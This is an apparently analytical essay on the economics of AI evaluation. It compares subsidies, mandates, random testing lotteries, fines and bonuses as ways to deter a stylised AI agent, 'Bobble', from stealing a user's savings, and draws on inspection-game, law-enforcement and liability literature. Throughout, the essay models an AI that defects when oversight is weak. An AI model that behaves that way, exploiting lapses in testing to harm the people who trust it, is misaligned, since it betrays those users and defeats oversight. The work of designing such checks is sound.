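Outside trust games, a subsidy might just move money from one player to the other. In one guessing game, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first 1; otherwise, the first pays the second 1. Without evaluation, the first player wins one time in ten and loses 0.8 on average. If she can see the second player's number for free, she wins every time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, evaluation never hurts the evaluator or helps the evaluated party. Evaluation can't raise the players' total payoff, which is always zero, so any money spent on it is wasted.

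A subsidy can also hurt the evaluator who receives it. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, in which the evaluator chooses the row and her payoff comes first:

| | Other player goes left | Other player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator goes up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Evaluator goes down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without evaluation, the other player does better going left whatever the evaluator does, so she goes down. She gets 2 and he gets 1. If a subsidy slightly exceeds the cost of evaluating, she always observes his choice before making her own, and he has to anticipate her response. She will go down if he goes left, which gives him 1, and up if he goes right, which gives him 2. He therefore goes right, and she gets 1 plus a small profit from the subsidy.

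She would be better off if everybody knew that she couldn't look. But she can't turn the money down, because once the other player has chosen, she always gains by looking. A small positive cost doesn't protect her either. If looking costs 0.1, the payoffs imply a second equilibrium in which she looks half the time and averages 0.95, although the original equilibrium, which gives her 2, remains.

The two founders with the password-protected profits would both lose from a subsidy. Their business is worth 100 to each. If one founder guesses her partner's password, she ends up with 200 and the partner with −10, while a wrong guess leaves her with −999.

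Discovering the password would raise her payoff from 100 to 200, so the information is worth 100 to her, and the partnership is safe as long as getting it costs at least that much. Below that, reliable cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. If refusing to start the business is worth 0 to both, the payoffs imply that at a cost of 20 her partner agrees to start it only 20% of the time. She then averages 20 and her partner averages 0. If a subsidy more than covers the cost, her partner always refuses. Solan and Yariv had already modelled players who buy noisy information about each other's decisions in *Games with Espionage*, and "espionage" is a better word than "evaluation" here, because the regulator would be subsidising a tool for theft.

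Subsidies can also decide which of several equilibria the players reach. Two hunters may need each other to catch a stag, and each may settle for a hare if she doubts that the other will turn up. If a subsidy makes it profitable for one hunter to check what the second is doing, the second can safely go after the stag, knowing that the first will follow. This removes the equilibrium in which both hunt hares. But in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, the same subsidy favors the driver whose choice the other can see. He can go straight, because she will see that he is doing so and have to swerve.

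### A subsidy that is too generous

So far the best cost has been either as low as possible or so high that nobody evaluates. Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game where the best cost lies in between. Either player, Alice or Bob, can walk out and get 0. If they go ahead, Bob chooses between two activities. One is a guessing game with a stake of 150, which Alice almost always loses because there are so many numbers to choose from. The other is a joint project worth 100 to each, with a password that Alice could use to take all 200, leaving Bob with 0.

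If evaluation is impossible, Bob chooses the guessing game and Alice, expecting this, walks out. If evaluation is free, Alice always evaluates, so Bob would lose the guessing game and get nothing from the project, and he walks out. In both cases they end up with nothing.

When evaluation costs 101, however, it is worth buying to avoid losing 150, but not just to gain 100 by stealing. Alice evaluates a quarter of the time, enough to keep Bob from choosing the guessing game more than once in 200 encounters. (The paper prints 1 in 400, but its payoffs give 1 in 200.) She averages nearly 100 and he averages 75. His payoff is lower because she steals from him whenever she evaluates and finds that he has chosen the project.

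With these payoffs, both players can gain only if the evaluation costs Alice between 100 and 180. Suppose its price is 250. Without a subsidy, Alice wouldn't buy it and the two wouldn't deal. A subsidy of 100 reduces her cost to 150, and both come out ahead. A subsidy of 160 reduces it to 90, which makes the evaluation worth buying for theft alone, and Bob can no longer expect to earn anything. A regulator setting the subsidy therefore needs to know what Alice could do with the information, as well as what Bob might do if she doesn't have it.

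### Telling which case applies

A regulator probably has no quick general test for which kind of game it faces. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether, in a given game with a given cost, evaluation creates a new equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. This means the problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no known method stays fast as the problems grow.

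The proof builds on an older result that it is hard to tell whether a game has an equilibrium worth more than some amount x to the first player. Kovařík and colleagues embed such a game in a larger one, where evaluation leads the players to an outside option that gives the first player exactly x and the second more than the original game could. Evaluation then benefits both players only if the original game has no equilibrium worth more than x to the first player. So anyone who could quickly tell whether evaluation benefits both players could also quickly tell whether the original game has such an equilibrium.

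This result concerns the worst case, and it matters less for small games like Alice's, which anybody can solve by hand. Even for large games, the difficulty disappears if the evaluation is cheap and the payoffs have no special ties or coincidences. In every equilibrium of such a game, each player uses at most two actions, and a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. Filling in the table correctly is probably harder for a regulator, since the password game and the trust game differ mainly in what the evaluator can do with what she learns.

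### Subsidising the response to an inspection

Free and accurate information can make people worse off. *Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes* (Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma, 2024) studies systems whose parts belong to different owners, such as a road network run by several local authorities. Each owner can repair its part or do nothing, and everyone suffers if the system fails.

In one example, a system needs two parts to work, and each part has a different owner. The first part is broken with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.9. A repair costs 0.3 and always succeeds, and a system failure costs each owner 1. The expected costs before any inspection are below, with the first owner's cost listed first:

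| | Owner 2 does nothing | Owner 2 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 does nothing | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| Owner 1 repairs | 1.2, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Owner 2 does better by repairing, whether or not owner 1 repairs. Given that owner 2 will repair, owner 1 does better by repairing too. Each pays 0.3, and the system works.

Suppose that a free public inspection now reveals that the first part is broken.

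| | Owner 2 does nothing | Owner 2 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 does nothing | 1, 1 | 1, 1.3 |
| Owner 1 repairs | 1.2, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3 |

It is still an equilibrium for both owners to repair, but now it is also an equilibrium for neither to repair. Owner 2 used to repair in the hope that the first part was sound. Now owner 2 knows it isn't, so a repair is useless unless owner 1 makes one too. If neither repairs, the inspection has left each owner 0.7 worse off. An owner who foresees this may prefer not to inspect.

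Balcan and colleagues say that the value of information is negative here. They compare the equilibria before and after the inspection, so their measure includes the other player's reaction. Kovařík and colleagues use the term differently, for a measure that holds the other player's behavior fixed and so can never be negative.

The planner can eliminate the bad equilibrium by subsidising the repair. Subsidising the inspection would not help, because it is already free. If owner 2 does nothing, owner 1 pays 0.3 for a repair that reduces the risk of failure by only 0.1. With a subsidy of just over 0.2, owner 1 repairs whatever owner 2 does, and owner 2 then repairs too. To avoid paying for repairs that owner 1 would have made without help, the planner can offer the subsidy only when an inspection finds the part broken.

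In another example, two commuters can share a ride that costs 5. The first could travel alone for 4. The second has two alternatives, one costing 2 and the other 6, but doesn't know which is which, so each has an expected cost of 4. They share the ride and pay 2.5 each. If the second commuter finds out which alternative is cheap, she takes it and the first travels alone for 4, so their total cost rises from 5 to 6.

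Balcan and colleagues propose a subsidy of just over 3 for the shared ride, which makes it the second commuter's best choice whatever the first one does. Their figures imply that just over 1 would be enough. With that subsidy, the first commuter prefers the shared ride even if he has to pay for it alone. Once the second commuter can count on him to take it, her half of the fare is slightly below 2, so she prefers it too. A planner that works out how the players will respond to each other can sometimes achieve the same result for about a third of the money.

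Finding the smallest sufficient subsidy becomes difficult in large systems. Balcan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to determine whether a given budget is enough to ensure that inspecting a part leaves no owner worse off. They suggest that a planner who manages many similar systems, such as infrastructure projects in neighboring counties, should learn from past cases instead of solving each new one separately. They show that the number of past cases needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The planner must still do the hard calculations for those cases, and the results are useful only if the new systems resemble the old ones.

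## Requiring the evaluation

A regulator can also get Alice to evaluate without paying her. Under a mandate, she must have the AI tested before she hands over her savings, and she owes the regulator a fine of M if she trusts Bobble blindly. She can still walk out without owing anything. The programmer still charges 7, and Bobble's payoffs don't change.

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
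| Alice trusts blindly | 25 − M, 25 | −100 − M, 150 |
| Alice evaluates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

### How a fine can leave Alice better off

With a fine of M, skipping the evaluation saves Alice 7 − M instead of 7. A fine below 7 has the same effect on behavior as a subsidy of the same size. Bobble defects with probability (7 − M)/100, and Alice still evaluates five times in six. If M is above 7, evaluating is better for Alice than blind trust whatever Bobble does. Theft then earns Bobble nothing, so it is always honest in any equilibrium with trade.

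| Fine M | Alice evaluates | Bobble defects | Fines paid per encounter | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/6 | 7% | 0 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 3.5 | 5/6 | 3.5% | 0.58 | 17.13 | 25 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 1% | 1.00 | 17.75 | 25 |
| 7.01 | always | 0% | 0 | 18.00 | 25 |

Alice gains from the fine even though it can only take money from her. It gives her a reason to evaluate besides the risk of theft, so less theft is enough to keep her evaluating. With a fine of 3.5, she pays an average of 0.58 in fines, but the fall in theft is worth 1.46 to her. With a fine above 7, she always pays for the evaluation and never owes the fine or loses her savings.

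### Supplying the commitment Alice lacks

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls his idea that power over an adversary may depend on "the power to bind oneself". A fine above 7 gives Alice that power, because she can no longer save money by skipping the evaluation. Bobble can then count on the evaluation without having to trust Alice.

Kovařík's courier example shows how much harder some promises are to keep than others. Alice wants Bob to deliver a package and fears that he will steal it. Any one of three promises would solve the problem if the other side believed it.

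| Promise | Temptation to break it |
|---|---|
| Bob will not steal the package | 900 |
| Alice will take revenge if he does | 100,000 |
| Alice will have Bob's delivery robot checked before she trusts it | 100 |

Revenge is so bad for Alice because she would risk jail. The check costs only what a programmer friend charges for a quick look at the robot's code.

Comparing 100 with 100,000 overstates the benefit of evaluation, because Bob's promise not to steal is a much easier alternative to revenge. Evaluation reduces the temptation that somebody must resist by a factor of nine, from 900 to 100. In the running example, the temptation falls by a factor of about 18, from 125 to 7.

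We can't calculate how much money evaluation saves from these ratios alone. Kovařík imagines that a plain promise costs nothing and is credible up to a temptation of 5, while a lawyer's contract costs 100 and is credible up to 100,000. At those prices, reducing the temptation from 900 to 100 saves nothing, because the parties need the lawyer in both cases. Reducing it to 4 would save the whole legal fee. A mandate is therefore most useful when Alice has no cheap way to bind herself and the regulator already has the power to fine her.

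### The limits of a mandate

Under a mandate, if Bobble is honest, Alice earns 25 minus the cost of the evaluation, so she walks out if the evaluation costs more than 25. This is still better than having no mandate, when trade stops at a cost of 20. If the programmer charged 22, for example, Alice and Bobble would not trade unless somebody intervened. With a mandate and a fine above 22, Alice would earn 3 and Bobble 25.

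A mandate can do harm if something else already deters Bobble from stealing. Suppose Alice knows she can safely trust Bobble because theft carries a fine of 126. A mandate would then cost her 7 per deal, and she would learn nothing new from the evaluation. If the evaluation cost 30 instead, the mandate would prevent a deal that was already safe.

A mandate also doesn't strictly rule out the equilibrium in which Alice walks out. The fine doesn't affect what she earns from evaluating, so she still walks out if she thinks the chance of cooperation is below 28%. A subsidy would lower that threshold.

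A fine above 7 does make the bad equilibrium fragile, as a large enough fine on Bobble would. Bobble is willing to be dishonest only if it is certain she will leave. If it sees even a small chance she will evaluate, it will be honest, and she can safely come back.

Enforcement is also difficult, because the regulator has to find out whether Alice evaluated Bobble before trusting it. If the regulator checks only one deal in ten, the fine must exceed 70 for the expected penalty to exceed 7. The regulator also has to know that the evaluation was real. Once Bobble is reliably honest, Alice knows what the programmer will find, so she would rather buy a worthless certificate for 1 than a real test for 7. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) describes the same obstacle in auditing, where outsiders may be unable to tell whether the auditor has made any effort.

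### Requiring only some evaluations

Requiring an evaluation in every deal makes Alice buy more evaluations than she needs to keep Bobble honest. The regulator could instead hold a lottery for each deal, after Bobble has committed to a particular AI, that requires an evaluation with probability r. Alice owes a fine above 7 if she skips a required evaluation, but she may trust blindly when none is required.

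A lottery that requires evaluation at a rate just above 5/6 is enough to keep Bobble honest, as with any binding commitment to evaluate. The lottery leaves Alice with 19.17, compared with 18 under the universal mandate. When it doesn't require an evaluation, she trusts Bobble without one and is safe, because Bobble chose its AI before it could know the lottery's result.

The lottery barely changes how often Alice evaluates, but it lowers Bobble's defection rate from 7% to zero. Fining Alice 6.99 each time she trusts blindly would produce almost the same behavior, but she would pay the fine in one of every six encounters. The lottery saves her that expense, an average of 1.17 per encounter.

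In the theory of inspection games, this kind of commitment is known as inspector leadership. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, consider an inspector who announces a strategy in advance and sticks to it. The inspected party then obeys the rules at a rate of inspection that, without the announcement, would leave some violations. (An inspector who profits from violations might not want to deter them.)

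The regulator can reduce the number of evaluations further by fining Bobble a sum f whenever it fails one. Theft now earns 150 if Alice trusts blindly and −f if she evaluates. Honesty is better for Bobble when

150(1 − r) − fr < 25, or r > 125/(150 + f).

| Fine for failing an evaluation | Required rate | Alice's average fees | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/6 | 5.83 | 19.17 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 3.50 | 21.50 |
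| 350 | 1/4 | 1.75 | 23.25 |
| 1,100 | 1/10 | 0.70 | 24.30 |
| 12,350 | 1/100 | 0.07 | 24.93 |

A bonus for passing lowers the required rate as much as a fine of the same size, but it costs the regulator money. A bonus of 100 would also reduce the rate to one half, and the regulator would pay an average of 50 per deal.

### Fewer evaluations, larger fines

The table illustrates a trade-off that Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, made central to the economics of law enforcement. He assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from their other options. An enforcer can discourage them by increasing either the probability of conviction, p, or the punishment, f. The enforcer aims to minimize the total loss from the offenses, from catching and convicting offenders, and from punishing them.

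Halving the probability of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the expected punishment pf unchanged. If offenders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages, they commit as many offenses as before, but the enforcer spends less on police and courts. Becker concludes that the loss is then smallest when the probability is close to zero and the punishment correspondingly severe. If offenders dislike risk, the case is even stronger, because a small chance of a severe punishment deters them more than a large chance of a mild one.

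If Bobble fails an evaluation, it loses the 150 it hoped to steal and also pays the fine. Honesty therefore requires r(150 + f) > 125, where r is the probability of an evaluation, f is the fine, and 125 is the temptation to steal. Halving the evaluation rate from 5/6 to 5/12 takes a fine of 150.

Bobble's ability to pay limits this policy. An AI that fails the test hasn't stolen anything yet, so the fine has to come out of the company's other assets. If those are worth 100, no fine can bring the required rate below one half.

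Becker gives several other reasons not to push the trade-off to the extreme:

- Some offenders may like risk, in which case a higher probability deters them more than a proportionally larger punishment. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States that point this way.
- Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very harsh, so severity can make convictions more expensive to obtain.
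- Society may object to punishing a few offenders very heavily while most go free.

Becker finds that when an enforcer can choose both the probability and the severity of punishment, a rise in the harm done by an offense is a reason to increase both. The American figures he reports fit this pattern, with higher conviction rates and longer prison terms for more serious crimes. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, held that a less certain punishment should be more severe. Becker agrees if the probability is fixed and the enforcer can choose only the severity.

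### What auditors gain from committing in advance

Economists have studied a similar problem in lending and insurance, called costly state verification. One party knows a fact, such as its own income, that the other can learn only through a costly audit. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) asks what contract the two should sign before the income is known.

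If each income report must either always or never trigger an audit, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed amount and faces an audit only after reporting an income too low to pay it. The threat of an audit deters the borrower from falsely reporting a low income. But Townsend also shows that random audits can be better for both sides, which he calls "a major criticism" of the simpler contract.

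To see why, suppose a borrower earns either 100 or 20, and owes 50 in a good year and 10 in a bad one. If he honestly reports a good year, he keeps 50. If he claims it was a bad year, he keeps 90 if he isn't audited and nothing if he is. If we ignore the audit fee, a risk-neutral borrower will be honest as long as the lender audits at least four in nine reports of a bad year. Auditing all of them would waste money, just as Alice wastes money by evaluating six times in six. Townsend's borrowers dislike risk, so even fewer audits would be enough.

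Random audits remain optimal for a tax authority under very general conditions, if it can commit to them. The best policy also rewards taxpayers found honest in an audit. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, finds a related pattern when the party in charge can dictate actions but can't pay for them. If that party can fully commit, it leaves the most efficient agents uninspected, inspects those in the middle at random and excludes the least efficient. It gives better terms to agents it inspects and finds truthful.

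*Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* examines an insurer that can't commit to auditing claims. Without that commitment, the policyholder sometimes lies about the size of a loss, much as Bobble steals 7% of the time. The best insurance contract then pays more than the full amount for large losses and, on average, less than the full amount for small ones.

Committing to random audits is difficult because outsiders can't easily check whether the auditor is keeping to the plan. Townsend assumes a device, such as an urn, whose odds both parties know. If Alice ran the lottery herself, she could claim that the draw hadn't required her to evaluate, and an observer would need a long record of her dealings to notice that she was evaluating too rarely. For this reason, Pollrich calls such policies extremely difficult to monitor. The regulator should therefore run the lottery and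 publish each result once Bobble can no longer change its AI.

Predictable inspections can work better than random ones when the inspector's reputation is its only reason to carry them out. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study a long relationship in which the inspected party must work to stay compliant. They find that the inspector gets the most compliance by inspecting on a fixed schedule. A missed inspection is much easier to detect on a fixed schedule than when inspections are random. The inspected party may respond to one by no longer making an effort, so the inspector has a reason to turn up.

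Delegation is another substitute for commitment. A government may be unable to commit to a detailed plan for tax audits because the public can't see how it allocates its audit budget. In theory, it can do as well as it would with full commitment by delegating the audits to a manager whose pay depends on publicly visible totals. It could not do as well by committing directly to the same totals.

### When an enforcer prefers not to commit

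Becker and the economists who followed him generally assume that the enforcer commits first and the offender responds. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) shows that the enforcer sometimes does better by waiting. For example, an environmental agency could commit to investigating every oil spill equally hard, or it could decide how hard to investigate after seeing the size of the spill.

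In their model, the offender chooses how serious an offense to commit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the enforcer chooses a probability of detection. Catching the offender undoes some or all of the harm, so the enforcer has a reason to investigate even without a commitment. One of their numerical examples gives these results, where the enforcer's loss is the remaining harm plus the cost of enforcement:

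| Order of moves | Seriousness of offense | Probability of detection | Enforcer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose without seeing the other's choice | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Enforcer commits first | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Offender acts first, enforcer responds | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.4 |

The enforcer does best by waiting to see the offense before choosing how thoroughly to investigate. Committing to a level of investigation in advance is second best, and choosing with neither commitment nor knowledge of the offense is worst. When the enforcer waits, an offender who knows that a bigger offense will bring a more thorough investigation limits the offense to avoid one. The offense is slightly more serious than under commitment, but the enforcer saves more on investigations than it loses from the extra harm.

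If the penalty is low, committing to more enforcement deters little, so the enforcer prefers to wait. In a version where the offender's gain rises in proportion to the offense and the cost of enforcement rises with the square of the probability of detection, commitment is better only if the penalty exceeds a quarter of the gain.

Leshem and Tabbach suggest that this might help explain why violence rose in Mexico after President Felipe Calderón began a campaign against drug trafficking in late 2006. If the government had previously adjusted its response to the gangs' conduct, the gangs may have had a reason for restraint. A commitment to fight them regardless of their conduct would remove that reason. Leshem and Tabbach offer this as an illustration and don't test it against other explanations.

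The result also depends on what the enforcer can commit to. Leshem and Tabbach allow only a uniform policy that applies the same probability to every offense. They note that Mookherjee and Png, in earlier work, assumed that an enforcer could commit to a schedule with a different level of enforcement for each level of offense. Such a schedule would combine the advantages of commitment and flexibility, but it requires a much stronger power to commit.

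Alice can't benefit from waiting, because she sees no sign of a theft until she has either paid for the evaluation or lost her savings. Her costs are another reason to commit. Leshem and Tabbach find that the enforcer prefers to commit when it can get any probability of detection for a fixed fee, and paying the programmer 7 makes detection certain. Waiting makes more sense for a regulator that investigates thefts afterward, if it can see how much is missing and recover the money.

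## When the evaluator is the cheaper target

A regulator that wants Alice to trust Bobble, and Bobble to deserve it, can pay or fine either of them, or it can do the testing itself. The table compares five instruments, each just large enough to make Bobble reliably honest, using the payoffs from Kovařík and colleagues. (In practice, each amount or rate has to be slightly higher, to break a tie.)

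| Instrument | Regulator's outlay per encounter | Largest sanction that must be credible | What the regulator must observe | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for Bobble | 125 | None | Whether Bobble was honest | Taxpayers |
| Fine on Bobble | 0 | 125, on Bobble | Whether Bobble stole | Nobody, if the fine deters theft |
| Full cost subsidy | 7 | None | Whether Alice really evaluated | Taxpayers |
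| Mandate | 0 | 7, on Alice | Whether Alice really evaluated before trusting | Alice |
| Random evaluation at public expense | 5.83 | None | What the AI will do, in five encounters out of six | Taxpayers |

In the last row, the regulator commits to testing the AI in five encounters out of six, after Bobble has submitted it, and telling Alice the result. Like the full subsidy, this rules out the equilibrium in which Alice walks out, but it costs less. Alice trusts any AI that passes, so Bobble can always earn something by being honest. Stealing earns nothing if she walks away from untested AIs, and if she trusts them, a testing rate slightly above 5/6 makes honesty the better choice.

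### A rule for the regulator's budget

A regulator that can't fine anyone has to choose between paying Bobble and paying for evaluations. Fully subsidizing evaluations costs it c per encounter, while a bonus for Bobble costs as much as the temptation, so the subsidy is cheaper whenever c is below the temptation. In the running example, c is 7 and the temptation is 125. For the courier with the delivery robot, c is 100 and the temptation is 900.

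The rule can also favor the bonus. Suppose Bobble could take at most 30 by cheating, so that its temptation was only 5. A bonus of 5 would cost less than a subsidy of 7. Random evaluation would cost even less, an average of 1.17, because Bobble would have to face a test in only one encounter out of six. Theft would then earn it 30 × 5/6 = 25, the same as honesty. In general, random evaluation at public expense is cheaper than a bonus whenever one evaluation costs less than the most Bobble could get by stealing, which is 150 in the running example.

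Neither comparison favors acting on Alice over a fine that works, because the regulator spends nothing on such a fine. If it can credibly threaten Bobble with a fine of more than 125, it has little reason to involve Alice. The case for acting on her depends on what might prevent the fine from working.

### Companies that cannot pay

One obstacle is that Bobble may not have the money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models people who might cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they can't lose more than they have. Such people take too little care, and they take up activities they would avoid if they bore the full risk. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

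A fine of 126 deters Bobble only to the extent that the regulator can collect it. If the regulator can recover only W, it has to make up the rest of Bobble's temptation, 125 − W, in some other way. When W is below 118, this gap is larger than the price of one evaluation, so subsidizing Alice's evaluation in full costs the regulator less than closing the gap with a bonus.

The regulator could instead refuse to let Bobble trade unless it held enough assets to pay the fine, but this would also keep out honest companies that are short of capital. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A rule requiring assets of $2 million would exclude owners who would gladly pay the $100,000. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds, in a later model, that the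 best asset requirement is always lower than the potential harm. People whose assets are only slightly below that level have almost the right incentives, so excluding them does more harm than good.

Compulsory insurance avoids some of this exclusion. Suppose a person with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, they pay a premium of $5,000, so they take the risk more seriously when deciding whether to go ahead.

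Insurance also makes them more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions and set the premium accordingly. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves them $500, compared with $100 if they had no insurance. If the insurer can't observe their precautions, they have less reason to be careful, because it will cover much of the loss. Paying the premium also weakens their incentives, since it leaves them with less to lose.

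An insurer that sets premiums this way has to evaluate its customers. An insurer that had to compensate Alice for theft would have the same reason as Alice to test the AI, and the same temptation to save 7 by skipping the test.

### Missed thefts and wrongful fines

Even a company with plenty of money may escape a fine it deserves or pay one it doesn't. Suppose the regulator detects a theft with probability d and mistakenly fines an honest company with probability w. With a fine of F, theft earns Bobble 150 − dF and honesty earns it 25 − wF. Honesty is better when

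F > 125/(d − w).

If the regulator detects 25% of thefts and fines 5% of honest conduct, the fine must reach 125/0.20 = 625 to deter theft. An honest Bobble then expects to lose 5% of 625, or 31.25, which is more than its profit of 25, so the fine also drives honest companies out of the market.

The next table keeps the detection rate at 25% and varies the rate of wrongful fines.

| Honest conduct fined | Fine needed | Honest Bobble's expected loss | What it keeps on average |
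|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0 | 25 |
| 1% | 521 | 5.21 | 19.79 |
| 4% | 595 | 23.81 | 1.19 |
| 5% | 625 | 31.25 | −6.25 |

Bobble stays in the market only if the regulator fines thefts more than six times as often as it fines honest conduct. The ratio is six because theft earns six times as much as honesty.

As Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note, standard economic theory treats convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one as equally damaging to deterrence. The same holds in the formula for F, where only the difference between d and w matters. But the two errors affect honest companies differently. If the detection rate falls from 25% to 20%, the fine must rise to 833, and an honest Bobble expects to lose 41.67. If the rate of wrongful fines rises from 5% to 10% instead, the fine must rise to the same amount, but the expected loss is 83.33.

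The regulator could return the money through a flat refund of 31.25 per deal. This would restore an honest Bobble's average profit to 25 and leave the difference in profit between honesty and theft unchanged. The regulator would break even, because it collects an average of 31.25 per honest deal in wrongful fines. But Bobble would still need to be able to pay 625, more than four times what it could have stolen, whenever the regulator made a mistake, and it would need to be willing to run that risk.

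Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, assume that the government can't subsidize companies in this way. In their model, courts sometimes hold safe companies liable for failing to take precautions they didn't need, so some of those companies never open. A regulator can get them to open by examining companies in advance and limiting the liability of those it finds safe. In their example, the regulator examines designs for nuclear plants and requires extra precautions only for those it judges unsafe. This can help even if the regulator sometimes makes mistakes too.

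Their argument requires that a company's activity be worth more to society than to the company. Alice's deal with Bobble meets this condition, because it creates 50 in total and Bobble gets only 25. If Bobble leaves for fear of wrongful fines, Alice loses her 25 too. A mistaken evaluation would do less damage than a mistaken fine, because an honest Bobble would lose one deal worth 25 instead of paying a penalty of 625.

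Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that a company that has passed an examination should be fully exempt from penalties if something goes wrong, provided that even careless companies do more good than harm. Otherwise, it should face reduced damages. They suggest that exemption might be efficient for some medicines with very high social benefits, but not for cars or airplanes.

### Harm that a fine cannot undo

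Even a well-designed fine may fail to deter a few companies that are desperate or wrongly expect to escape it. An evaluation can prevent the loss, while a fine comes after it. If the regulator gives the fine to Alice, the money can make up for stolen savings, but it can't reverse a death.

With 100 at stake, evaluating every company breaks even when 7% of them would steal despite the fines. If the loss were 10,000 and unrecoverable, evaluation would break even at 0.07%. A regulator dealing with severe and irreversible harm may therefore want evaluations even if its fines deter almost everyone.

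Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between penalties after the event and rules beforehand: what the authorities and private parties know about the risk, whether offenders can pay, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. In Alice's case, limited assets and undetected thefts favor evaluation. Running costs favor the fine, because the regulator prosecutes only when something goes wrong, while the programmer charges 7 for every test.

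In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), using both penalties and rules is generally better than relying on either. Penalties alone are too weak because some offenders escape or can't pay, and rules alone are imperfect because the regulator doesn't know enough about the risks.

The running example shows how much the combination can save. Suppose the regulator detects every theft but can recover only 100, which leaves a thieving Bobble with 50. Closing the gap with a bonus would cost 25 per deal. If the regulator also tests half of all AIs at random, theft earns 50 × 1/2 = 25, and the average outlay is 3.5. If Bobble also owes 100 for failing a test, a testing rate of one in six is enough:

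50 × 5/6 − 100 × 1/6 = 25.

The outlay is then 1.17 per encounter, compared with 5.83 for random evaluation without a fine. So a fine too small to deter theft by itself can still make evaluation much cheaper.

### Money moved and resources used up

The budget rule counts every dollar the regulator spends as a cost. For society as a whole, a bonus of 125 is mostly a transfer from taxpayers to Bobble, while an evaluation uses up 7 worth of a programmer's time, which is a real loss.

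Transfers aren't free, however, because taxes discourage some useful work and trade. Suppose that raising 1 of public money wastes an additional λ. A bonus then costs society 125λ, and a full subsidy costs it 7(1 + λ). The bonus is cheaper when

125λ < 7(1 + λ), or λ < 7/118.

This is about 6%. The table uses a waste of about 25 cents per dollar, an estimate Schwartzstein and Shleifer cite from research in public finance.

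| Instrument | Public money spent | Resources used up by evaluation | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for Bobble | 125 | 0 | 31.25 |
| Fine on Bobble | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full cost subsidy | 7 | 7 | 8.75 |
| Mandate | 0 | 7 | 7.00 |
| Random evaluation at public expense | 5.83 | 5.83 | 7.29 |

At this rate of waste, the mandate does slightly better than publicly funded random evaluation because Alice pays for the tests herself, although it requires more of them. A lottery that required Alice to evaluate in five deals out of six would cost 5.83 and need no public money. These figures leave out the cost of checking compliance and prosecuting violators.

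The social-cost rule can contradict the budget rule. With 25% waste, a bonus has a lower social cost than a full subsidy if the temptation is less than five times the price of an evaluation. If Bobble's temptation were 30, for example, the regulator would spend 30 on a bonus and only 7 on a subsidy, but the social cost would be 7.50 for the bonus and 8.75 for the subsidy. (Random evaluation would have a lower social cost than either, at 4.77.) The regulator might still hesitate to use a bonus, since it would pay honest companies as much as they could have stolen.

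### One evaluation for many customers

Bobble probably sells the same AI to more than one saver. If it has 100 customers like Alice and they all see the same test result, one evaluation costing 7 protects all of them. A bonus would have to outweigh the temptation to rob all 100, so it would cost 12,500. A fine would have to be just as large, which makes it more likely that Bobble couldn't pay it.

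Sharing the result also gives each customer a reason to let somebody else pay for the evaluation. Suppose customers decide independently whether to buy one, then all see any results before deciding whether to trust Bobble. With two customers, Bobble is indifferent between honesty and theft when the chance that neither evaluates is 1/6, so each skips the evaluation about 41% of the time. Buying one helps a customer only if Bobble is stealing and the other customer hasn't bought one, so its expected benefit is 100q × 0.41, where q is the probability that Bobble steals. This equals the fee of 7 when q is about 17%.

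The table shows the equilibrium in which all customers behave alike and sometimes evaluate.

| Customers | Chance that somebody evaluates | Bobble defects | Average payoff per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 16.25 |
| 2 | 83% | 17% | 13.71 |
| 3 | 79% | 20% | 13.00 |
| 100 | 65% | 20% | 13.00 |

Each customer does worse than Alice did on her own, even though the evaluation could now protect everyone at the same cost of 7. Bobble's defection rate stops rising at 20% because above that rate nobody would trust an untested AI, and theft would earn nothing.

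In another equilibrium, one customer evaluates five times in six, and the others never evaluate but rely on her. Bobble then defects only 7% of the time. The customer who evaluates averages 16.25 and each of the others averages 22.08, so every customer would prefer that someone else do the evaluating.

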